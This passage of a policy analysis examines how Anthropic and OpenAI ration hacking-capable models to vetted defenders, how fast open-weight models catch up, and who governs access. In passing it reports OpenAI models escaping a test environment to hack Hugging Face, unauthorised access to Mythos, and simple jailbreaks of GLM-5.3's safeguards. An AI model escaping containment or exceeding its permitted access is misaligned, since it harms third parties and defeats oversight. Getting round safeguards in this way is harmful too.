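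On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by scale is a reasonable way to ration a dangerous model, but a small-town waterworks could not come close to qualifying, so any benefit had to reach it through its suppliers.

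Some of those suppliers have since gained access. Dragos has joined Glasswing, and in October Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program admitted Rockwell Automation, whose controllers Iranian-backed hackers had attacked that spring. The complaint has therefore largely been resolved for the big suppliers, about half a year after Glasswing began.

Glasswing's members are now moving into Anthropic's larger Cyber Verification Program. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded the program from one level of access to three and assigned Glasswing's members to the highest. The table shows the levels as of early December, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

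| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

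All three tiers include Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by tier. Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most infrastructure operators, and it works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. No one needs approval to use Anthropic's public models to review code, patch known flaws or sort alerts, which covers much of what a small utility might want.

### How Anthropic checks and removes users

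Individuals must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and attests that it has certain security measures. For Red Team Access, these include background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

A penetration-testing firm also has to prove that it does this work, for instance with an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without these can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. Independent testers can't get this tier.

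Approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a firm that tests a utility's systems needs a second approval for client work, which takes about another week. The firm's staff must operate the model, and the utility receives only the finished report. If the test involves attacking a power grid, the firm may also need Specialized Access.

These checks should stop most casual criminals, but they are less likely to stop a state that can register a company, hire certified testers and wait a year. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) partly addresses this risk. Anthropic considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

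After approval, Anthropic normally keeps a record of what users ask and what the model answers, so that it can look for misuse. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people review the flags. Some organisations are exempt from this record-keeping. Anthropic forbids extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data at every tier, and it can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies.

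The limits on user numbers can also shut out honest defenders. An organisation that exceeds its limit on Anthropic's developer console loses the programme's access for everyone until it removes somebody. A red team could lock itself out during an emergency by adding a 76th person.

### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added tiers for people willing to prove they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The scheme is now called Daybreak Access, and by September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces.

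Daybreak Blue makes some models less likely to refuse defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and writing exploits, and adds models specialised in security. Only organisations can apply for Red, and they need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the newest of the specialised models.

The difference between the tiers matters most for OpenAI's best general models. According to OpenAI, Blue users get the same safeguards as the public on GPT-6.2 Astra, and have to switch to an older model such as GPT-6 Sol to get fewer refusals. OpenAI recommends Blue for most security teams, so most of them get fewer refusals only on older, less capable models. Anthropic's lowest tier, by contrast, includes its newest models.

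Individuals need to be at least 18, have a paid account, pass an identity check and own a physical security key. Organisations go through a business check, and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* requires those with Red access to use single sign-on, which lets them control staff logins in one place. By default, GPT-6 Cyber also accepts requests from outside programs only if they come from approved network addresses. Daybreak is for internal work, so a vendor that wants to serve customers has to go through a separate partner programme.

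People can lose access for mundane reasons. If an individual turns off the required account protection or no longer has a qualifying key registered, OpenAI may withdraw approval, and the user must then repeat the identity check and reapply. OpenAI also removed some Blue users because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, but OpenAI does not list them.

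### From permission to use

Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official, told Nextgov/FCW that companies asking for Mythos also needed to think about what to do with it: "when they get it, where do they start?" Unlike a bank's security team, a small town with two plant operators and no security staff probably can't answer that question.

To use Daybreak as an organisation, the town would have to fill in a form, pass the business check, find the right administrator settings and decide who may use the model. OpenAI then advises naming one person to run the first job and another to review the results. The two operators could take these roles, but neither would know whether the model's advice about a firewall was right.

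Anthropic's Defense Access is simpler to set up because it switches on automatically after approval on ordinary paid plans. From 15 December, however, it will require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. Meeting that requirement would make the town safer, but it would also add work for the people who already run the plant.

Even then, the town would need a person to track down its exposed modem. A new group is offering free, more traditional help to water utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*).

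OpenAI accepts that access is useful only with training and support. In September it held its second meeting for utilities, with participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia. Together they serve more than half the US population, so many were probably large companies. Small utilities are harder to reach through meetings because they can't easily spare anyone to attend.

### Insiders, stolen accounts and wrong refusals

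Glasswing's restrictions failed on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when a handful of people in a private online chat group gained access to the model, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, but it still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems.

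David Lindner of Contrast Security said such a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. If each user independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking access in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 39 percent with 500 users and 99 percent with 5,000, the equivalent of 200 organisations with 25 users each. The operators of a scheme that size can't count on preventing every leak, so they have to catch leaks quickly.

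Lindner went further and concluded that China must already have breached Mythos too, but this is a guess. The chat group used a model that stayed on its host's servers, so the host could still cut the group off, whereas a thief who copied the parameters could use the model indefinitely.

Criminals also steal and resell ordinary AI accounts. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for usage he had not authorised, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. The security company Rapid7 says this market sells stolen accounts and hijacked API keys, the codes that let a program use a model without a person logging in.

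This explains the emphasis on physical security keys. Anthropic also requires Defense Access users to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and plans to stop accepting API keys from them on 15 December. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment would work for another three and a half days on average, nearly as long as the roughly four days the AI agents needed to break into Taiwan's government systems. None of these measures stops an employee from misusing a legitimate login, so monitoring is needed to catch that.

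Stricter checks and safeguards also turn away more honest defenders. Both companies warn that approved users may still be refused, and an engineer investigating a break-in may not be able to wait two weeks for a higher tier. Criminals who are refused can buy stolen accounts, which a hospital can't lawfully do. The hospital can use an open-weight model instead, but it would have to run the model itself and may get worse answers.

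### When open-weight models catch up

All these controls apply only to particular models on particular servers. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that access controls stop working once similar models are widely available, and that a developer cannot effectively update the safeguards of an open-weight model after release. Attackers can use such models without going through Glasswing or Daybreak.

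Restricting a model therefore delays attackers' access to its capabilities, and the benefit depends on how soon defenders can use the model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not open Mythos models to applicants for its verification programme until 6 October. If open-weight models trailed Mythos Preview by the four to seven months that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated, attackers could first have downloaded a similar model sometime between August and November. A hospital that applied in October would then have had at most a month's head start.

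That may be too pessimistic. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which would have left the hospital about two to eight months. Some defenders also got help earlier, from Fable 5 in June or the Claude Security scanner in August. But a utility typically needs months to test and install a fix, so even the longer estimate leaves little time to spare.

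Under the 2025 framework, a developer should loosen its restrictions as open-weight models catch up. Once attackers can download an equivalent model, denying a hospital access to the hosted one no longer protects anyone. The developer would still have reason to restrict its next model if it could do things no open-weight model can.

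## The argument that defence requires broad deployment

If restricting a model delays attackers by only a few months, defenders have to use those months or lose them. Several AI companies and policy researchers conclude that frontier models should reach defenders in general, and quickly. Broad deployment, in this sense, means making frontier capabilities usable by most defenders, including small ones. It need not mean publishing a model's parameters. The argument has five premises:

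1. Attackers will soon have comparable capabilities, whatever careful developers do.
2. Frontier models let defenders close weaknesses faster than other means do.
3. The weakest operators are many, so access for a few leaves most services exposed.
4. Developers can widen access without helping attackers as much as defenders.
5. Waiting costs more than acting.

Therefore, developers should deploy frontier models broadly for defence, and soon.

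### Who makes the argument

OpenAI published *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* on 29 April 2026, three weeks after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to invited partners. The paper argues against restricting such models to a very small number of partners, because "attackers will not wait", but it also rejects unrestricted release. It proposes "controlled acceleration", which means getting capable models to vetted defenders quickly, with stricter checks for more dangerous abilities.

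On 27 August, OpenAI and more than 100 other organisations made a similar case in an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The Irish Times lists Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, CrowdStrike, Visa and Mastercard among the signatories. They warn that AI-enabled attacks will become far more common within months, and urge everyone to use "the defenders' window", the period in which defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have widely. The signatories want every organisation to treat its worst weaknesses as urgently as an ongoing incident. They ask governments to pay for defence where operators can't, and AI companies to supply models, money and training.

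Kuntz and Williams write in CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that most assessments suggest China either already has models like Mythos or will have them in slightly less than a year. Before then, ideally within a few months, they want American organisations to patch the flaws that frontier models find, and afterwards to keep using AI to watch for new attacks. They also want the government to disclose any zero-days it discovers while reviewing new models, since a rival could find the same flaws within months.

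The argument for broad deployment applies an older idea. In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack instead of speeding up or slowing down technology as a whole. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. Its recommendations include AI-enhanced cyber defence, as *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes. But adaptation also includes simple mechanical safeguards, such as a float switch in a water tank, so accepting the general idea doesn't require supporting the use of frontier models.

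### How soon attackers will catch up

Open-weight models are the best guide to what attackers will have, because anyone can use them. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that these models lag the frontier on cyber by four to seven months, based mainly on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model from February on short hacking tasks, and one from the previous November on long simulated attacks.

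The gap has "broadly held" since then, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, became public in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that, on a small simulated company network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. This difference could easily be chance. Each success cost about $42 to run, and Kimi refused nothing. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models have. The networks had no staff defending them, so the results are better evidence of the gap between models than of the danger to a well-run utility.

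Other estimates are close to AISI's. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares GLM-5.3, which came out in August, with earlier closed models on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. His estimate puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) rate GLM-5.3 higher. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they treat it as similar to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete exploits, which would mean a lag of four to five months. They also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts.

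The lag may be longer for the hardest tasks. ExploitBench tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. The best open-weight model in July scored 32 percent, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), while Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. Still, four to seven months is a reasonable working estimate for most tasks, and the premise looks sound.

A careful developer can't do much about this alone. Within about three weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement, AISI had found that a second developer's model was roughly as good at expert-level hacking tasks. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites this result and concludes that restrictions still buy time for particular products, but that this class of capability has already spread. Lawfare interprets a call to action by the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking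 countries, as an admission that its member governments can no longer keep such capabilities from malicious users.

However, AI companies may themselves be shortening the lag. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers some of the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told Congress that efforts to secure infrastructure would be ineffective without a parallel effort against unauthorised distillation. If frontier releases help followers catch up, the companies' own products help make the first premise true.

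It is hard to tell how much distillation helps open-weight developers catch up. They matched Mythos 5 in about the usual time even though Anthropic had restricted it, which suggests that they did not need to copy that model. But they could still learn from the many other frontier models on general sale. Giving monitored accounts to a few thousand utilities would add little to the outputs that rivals can already collect, so distillation is a stronger objection to general release than to vetted access.

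Open-weight models are improving quickly, which also weakens the case for frontier models in particular. If attackers can download a model close to Mythos, defenders can too, and they can run it privately, without sending a plant's network plans to an AI company, and often more cheaply. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost an estimated $46 to run with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the Claude models whose performance it matched. A frontier model is some months ahead of these alternatives, which is useful to a company that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software. A small town benefits more from the setup help and technical support that come with a hosted service than from that lead, because it could not run an open-weight model by itself.

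### Frontier models or basic repairs

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence that early access helps defenders. It compares large American companies in Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology companies that Anthropic's terms exclude. After the launch, the Glasswing companies more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to the excluded companies, and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws.

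Attackers did not seem to benefit from the extra disclosures. Before Glasswing, they exploited about 1.4 percent of these companies' disclosed flaws within a month, and that share later fell by about two-thirds. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, and if disclosures double while that number stays the same, the share halves. The study is therefore good evidence that publishing more flaws did not cause more attacks, but weaker evidence that attacks became rarer. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the fixes, which utilities tend to be slow to do.

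For a small utility, basic hardening would almost certainly do more per dollar. The weaknesses listed in the open letter include misconfigurations, weak authentication, excessive permissions and unpatched software, most of which a utility can fix without discovering anything new. If a town's pump controller still has its factory password, an hour spent changing it is worth more than a list of newly discovered flaws. Kuntz and Williams concede that the strongest results for AI-enabled defence still come from controlled or pilot settings. The letter's signatories recommend cheaper models for broad coverage and frontier models only for the hardest problems.

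Supporters of the premise can reply that many utilities still have not made basic repairs that have been on official checklists for years. These utilities lack labour, and a model can supply some of it by reading a firewall's settings or drafting instructions for an operator. This is a fair point, but a model months behind the frontier could probably do most of that work.

Basic hardening also depends on other people's software, which has its own flaws. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examined the interval between a software maker publishing a fix in its code and users receiving it. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes for Firefox, and it produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each within 48 hours and for about $1,000 in computing. Setting up and testing the experiment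 cost more than $100,000. Similar attempts against Chrome failed.

A user who installed every Firefox update on the first day would still have been exposed. Software makers control most of the remedies. They can keep fixes private until an update is ready to ship, and they can release updates sooner. Frontier models can help them write and test fixes faster. The experiment therefore supports giving these models to companies like Mozilla much more than giving them to a waterworks.

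### Whether small operators need models of their own

The premise that a short list of members leaves most services without their own access is clearly true. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and Project Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion. Even if every member had been a water system, the project would have reached fewer than one in 200 of them.

A supplier with a frontier model can protect many customers at once, so each service doesn't necessarily need its own. OpenAI, among the best-known advocates of broad access, also takes this view, which brings it closer to its critics. It acknowledges in its plan that many small hospitals and water utilities "lack the capacity to operate frontier cyber models directly", and it intends to reach them through security vendors, industry groups and CISA-supported programmes.

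Excluding some software makers from a restricted programme may also do less harm than expected. Independent researchers, who earn bounties for finding flaws, had no access to Mythos. Mosk found that those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They had moved to software that the model had not yet searched. But bounties attract researchers to products whose makers pay them, and makers of older infrastructure equipment, such as pump controllers, may not offer any.

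Vendors can't fix some weaknesses. The manufacturer of a town's controller doesn't know that a contractor connected it to a mobile modem, and it may have gone out of business or be more interested in selling a new controller than in repairing the old one. Kuntz and Williams suggest that small businesses become safer when they move their data to large cloud providers, which protect all their customers to the same standard. A town can move its billing records this way, but its pump must stay on site, so someone still has to examine the particular plant. A regional adviser or a security firm could do this with a frontier model, and the town's two operators would not need to learn to use one.

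### The same skill for repair and attack

Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw and show that it matters, whether they want to repair it or exploit it. A model that can help defenders do this can also help attackers, so the premise that wider access helps defenders more has to depend on who gets access and when.

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model a game in which an AI developer decides when attackers and defenders each get a new model. The two sides then race to exploit or patch a set of flaws. The attacker's route is shorter because it needs only a working exploit, while the defender has to test a patch and wait for users to install it. Giving both sides the same model at the same time therefore doesn't help the defender and can make things worse. If the defender gets the model first, it can finish more of its work while the attacker still has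 the previous generation.

The result depends on the assumed structure of the race, which is realistic, and on estimates of how much AI speeds up each step, which are less certain because a panel of language models supplied them. The result supports giving defenders early access, an advantage they would lose if everyone received the models at the same time.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares how long attackers and defenders would take to find a substitute for a model that its developer withheld. In the paper's illustrative figures, a sophisticated attacker, such as a state, takes about 1.05 years on average and an ordinary defender about 1.43 years. After one year, 61 percent of these attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the model's parameters at the start would therefore make a difference to the other 39 percent of attackers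 and 50 percent of defenders, which seems to favour release.

But a third group, opportunistic attackers who lack the means to steal or copy a model, has almost no substitutes, so nearly all of them would gain from publication. They are also the people most likely to attack a small utility because it is easy. In Commey's model, a period of exclusive access for defenders followed by open release does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards, and much better than permanent restriction. However, the figures are assumptions, and changing them can make any of these policies, or release with almost no safeguards, the best option.

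Vetting changes the comparison because most opportunists would fail it. A state that already has an equivalent model gains little if an American hospital gets one too. Commey points out that withholding the model in that case would leave the hospital less protected without weakening the state. The premise is therefore plausible for vetted access and for services that return a patch without an exploit, but much less plausible for open release of a model more capable than any other available.

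### What waiting costs

Whether defenders can use the window depends on how long it lasts and how quickly they work. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender finishes deploying its protection before attackers obtain an equivalent model. If both times vary randomly around an average, and no public release cuts the window short, the chance is

lag / (lag + deployment time),

where both are averages. The deployment times below are invented, and five months is close to the lag that AISI measured.

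| Average time to deploy protection | Chance with a five-month lag | Chance with a ten-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (a cloud company) | 92% | 96% |
| Three months (a well-run utility) | 63% | 77% |
| One year (a slow utility) | 29% | 45% |

An early start matters because a slow utility that loses three of the five months is even less likely to finish in time. But working faster helps the slow utility more than any other change in the table. Cutting its deployment time from a year to three months raises its chance of finishing in time from 29 to 63 percent, while doubling the lag raises it only to 45 percent.

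Slower AI development could lengthen or shorten the window, depending on who slows down. If only the careful frontier companies slowed down, open-weight developers would keep catching up. A lag of two and a half months would leave the slow utility with a 17 percent chance. If open-weight developers also slowed down, or depend so heavily on distillation that they could not advance without new frontier models to copy, defenders would have longer to prepare for each new level of capability. They could also use the extra time to install the patches they already have.

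The open letter contains no request to slow development, although the Irish Times notes that some AI companies have asked governments for regulation that would slow it. Its signatories could argue that slowing open-weight developers would require agreement with China, while a utility can start its repairs today. This is a good reason to start repairs without waiting for an agreement, but an agreement is still worth pursuing because, in the table, a longer lag and faster repairs help more together than either does alone, giving a 77 percent chance. In a follow-up essay in 2025, Buterin similarly considered a temporary worldwide cut in computing power, as a last resort, to give defences time to catch up.

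Waiting has also done less harm so far than some people predicted. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls warnings that an open-weight model like Mythos would be a disaster. When GLM-5.3 arrived, the results looked to Lambert more like existing trouble speeding up than a collapse. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some called "Black October", then strained the companies that respond to break-ins. Lambert, who is not a security specialist, mostly stood by the original judgement but was "nervous about it". Even a few quiet months would be weak evidence of safety, because groups such as Volt Typhoon prepare for years before they do any damage.

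Acting too fast can also do harm, for instance when a badly tested patch stops a pump, so whether to wait depends on the action. Closing an exposed connection is urgent and carries very little risk. Connecting a new AI system to a plant's controls could reasonably wait until somebody has tested the system.

### An interested party

The companies that warn most about AI-enabled attacks also build the models that make such attacks easier, and they sell the proposed remedy. One critic compared this to "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". OpenAI announced its $1 billion programme for defenders a week after the letter, and defenders who join such programmes can later become paying customers.

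The comparison is partly fair. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open AI models, taking more than 17,000 actions. The day before the letter appeared, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*. But the comparison is also overstated, because an arsonist intends the fire, and much of the danger now comes from models that these companies did not release.

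Some supporters outside the AI companies also have an interest in broad deployment. CrowdStrike sells security products. Google's charitable arm paid for the CSIS report, and six large AI developers fund Meserole's organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Visa and Mastercard mostly buy security, so their signatures are slightly stronger evidence, although they gave up almost nothing by signing.

The companies' conflict of interest doesn't make the argument invalid, because whether the conclusion follows from the premises doesn't depend on who states them. But it is a good reason to check premises that we might otherwise accept on the companies' word.

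AISI, a government body, has measured the lag, so we don't need to trust the companies about it. Mosk, a university researcher, used public records to study what early access achieved. Other claims depend more on the companies' own accounts, including how well their vetting keeps attackers out and how much a subsidised model helps a small utility. The conflict of interest may also affect what advocates leave out. A letter drafted by a company that sells models was more likely to ask for wider use of them than for slower development or a fund to replace old controllers.

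### If a premise fails

The five premises don't stand or fall together, and a government or developer that rejects one can still accept a narrower policy.

If small operators can get most of the benefit through their suppliers, developers should concentrate on equipment makers, monitoring companies and regional advisers. They could measure success by how many utilities have fixed a weakness, which is more informative than how many have an account. This is largely what OpenAI proposes for small utilities, and it seems to me the best way to interpret "broad deployment" for a town without security staff.

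If open release would help attackers too much, developers could stage access, giving a model to vetted defenders first and to others as open-weight models catch up. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) defends this kind of middle position. It warns that limiting access to a closed circle makes the defensive benefit narrow and dependent on one company's private choices, while making a model broadly available may make attacks cheaper to try. The timing of each stage should depend on how far defenders have got with their repairs, because a fixed head start is worth little if they spend most of it applying for access.

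If attackers turned out to be years behind, developers could reasonably keep their most dangerous models within a small group for longer. Utilities would still benefit from the patches that group produced.

The claim most likely to be wrong, at least for small utilities, is that frontier models close weaknesses faster than other means. If it is wrong, hardening should come first, and public money should go to gateways, backups and people who can visit a plant, and only then to model access. Makers of browsers, firewalls and controllers need not wait, because they can search their products for weaknesses with the best available models while small utilities have someone disconnect their modems.

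## Who decides who gets access

Giving models to vetted defenders first requires deciding who those defenders are. That is one of four decisions, which in the United States are made by different people under different authorities.

| Decision | Who makes it now | On what authority |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model | The developer, after an optional government review | Ownership of the model |
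| Who gets it first | The developer, sometimes with government advice | The developer's own terms and a voluntary framework |
| Which countries may use it | The developer and the Commerce Department | The developer's terms and export-control law |
| Who may withdraw it | The developer and, for foreign users, the Commerce Department | Contracts and export-control law |

AI companies mostly decide who gets access to frontier models. No law entitles a hospital to one, so a hospital that a developer turns down can appeal only to that developer. The government's formal role is small, but it also has informal influence. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites reports that some leading developers have let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

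### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in May but called off the ceremony, reportedly after several prominent technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). He signed a narrower version on 2 June.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA, and any AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteer. The clearinghouse's job is to coordinate scanning to avoid duplicate work, confirm the flaws that participants find, and decide which to fix first. It could help with the backlog of reported but unpatched flaws by telling maintainers which reports matter most to power and water companies, but those companies would still have to install the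 fixes.

The order also directs CISA to help operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. CISA is to do this through directives, which bind only federal agencies, and guidance, which a rural hospital does not have to follow. The order provides no new money. The budget office is to look for existing grants for applicants who develop AI tools that detect vulnerabilities, but not for utilities that would use them. Less than three months after the order, CISA cut back its free assessments.

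The third part is a voluntary review before release. A developer can ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its hacking abilities exceed a threshold. The NSA's director decides, using classified tests. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing.

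The length of the review matters because trusted defenders wait along with everyone else. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Under Commey's formula, a well-run utility has a 63 percent chance of deploying its protection before attackers get an equivalent model, if attackers take five months on average. If a review holds back defenders but not attackers, a 14-day wait lowers that chance to 57 percent, a 30-day wait to 51 percent and a 90-day wait to 35 percent. The delay may do less harm than this, because officials could use the time to get the worst flaws fixed, and rivals who learn by copying a released model's outputs would have to wait too.

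The review also gives the NSA an early look at models that can find zero-days. The agency breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it has a reason to keep some flaws secret. Kuntz and Williams recommended that it disclose the flaws it finds during a review, but the order doesn't require this.

The White House announced that it had finished the review framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then, large companies had read it in a preview that largely left out open-source developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). That is unfair to small developers,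 who can't prepare for a test if only their larger rivals know the rules.

The administration has since concentrated on safety at the AI companies themselves. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October on a 120-day timetable and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They may make models safer, but they don't help utilities get access to them.

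### Proposals to let the government block models

As of early December, Congress was considering three proposals that would replace this voluntary system. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the proposals, none of which is law.

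| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Government's power to block | How it could delay defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Can block a dangerous model | Mostly by suspending a model they already use |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval | By holding up every new model until approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Can block release and issue emergency orders to halt | By holding up a model even inside the company |

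The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of that version from Trahan's office, describes a new under secretary who would license independent evaluators and receive reports of serious incidents. The revised bill, which Obernolte has not formally joined, is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. It would probably delay defenders least before a model's release, but a utility could lose a model it already relied on.

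Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would delay defenders most predictably, because it requires approval for each release. If approval took three months, defenders would lose as much time as they would under the 90-day review in the May draft. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would effectively formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that developers don't feel entirely free to skip the "voluntary" review.

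The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, so a block could keep the developer's own staff from using it to scan public code. The bill would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Its sponsors say its emergency power is targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months, about three times as long as open-weight models currently take to catch up with frontier models.

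None of these powers would stop an attacker from using a Chinese open-weight model that is already public. Blocking a model therefore denies attackers the most when that model is far more capable than anything they can download, which is also when defenders would gain the most from using it. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by letting regulators block a model's general release while vetted defenders use it, and by having reviews lapse if they aren't finished by a set deadline.

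Emergency shutdowns also need this kind of exception. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a separate bill, introduced in July, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. If the emergency were an AI-enabled attack on hospitals, a complete shutdown could also disable the tools the hospitals were using to contain it.

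### Access outside the United States

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. This did not legally contradict the order, because the department acted under a separate law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Still, the government's power to require a licence by letter makes a voluntary review less voluntary than it looks.

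The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreigners working in the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Users abroad got Fable back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites reports that the requirement was prompted by a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities.

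Legal commentators described this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running AI model. Earlier controls covered chips and model parameters, and officials had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export. The department had published no criteria, and its first letter made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

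The June withdrawal is the main evidence for the argument in *Sovereign by necessity?*, which has four steps:

1. Access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence.
2. A foreign government can withdraw that access within days.
3. Attackers keep similar capabilities regardless, through open-weight models and misuse of ordinary accounts.
4. Almost no country can build its own frontier models.

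The last step depends mostly on cost. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual size for frontier computing in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs about 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI programme, draws about 5 megawatts. The paper therefore advises governments to negotiate guarantees of continued access and to run open-weight models on computers in their own countries, which would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

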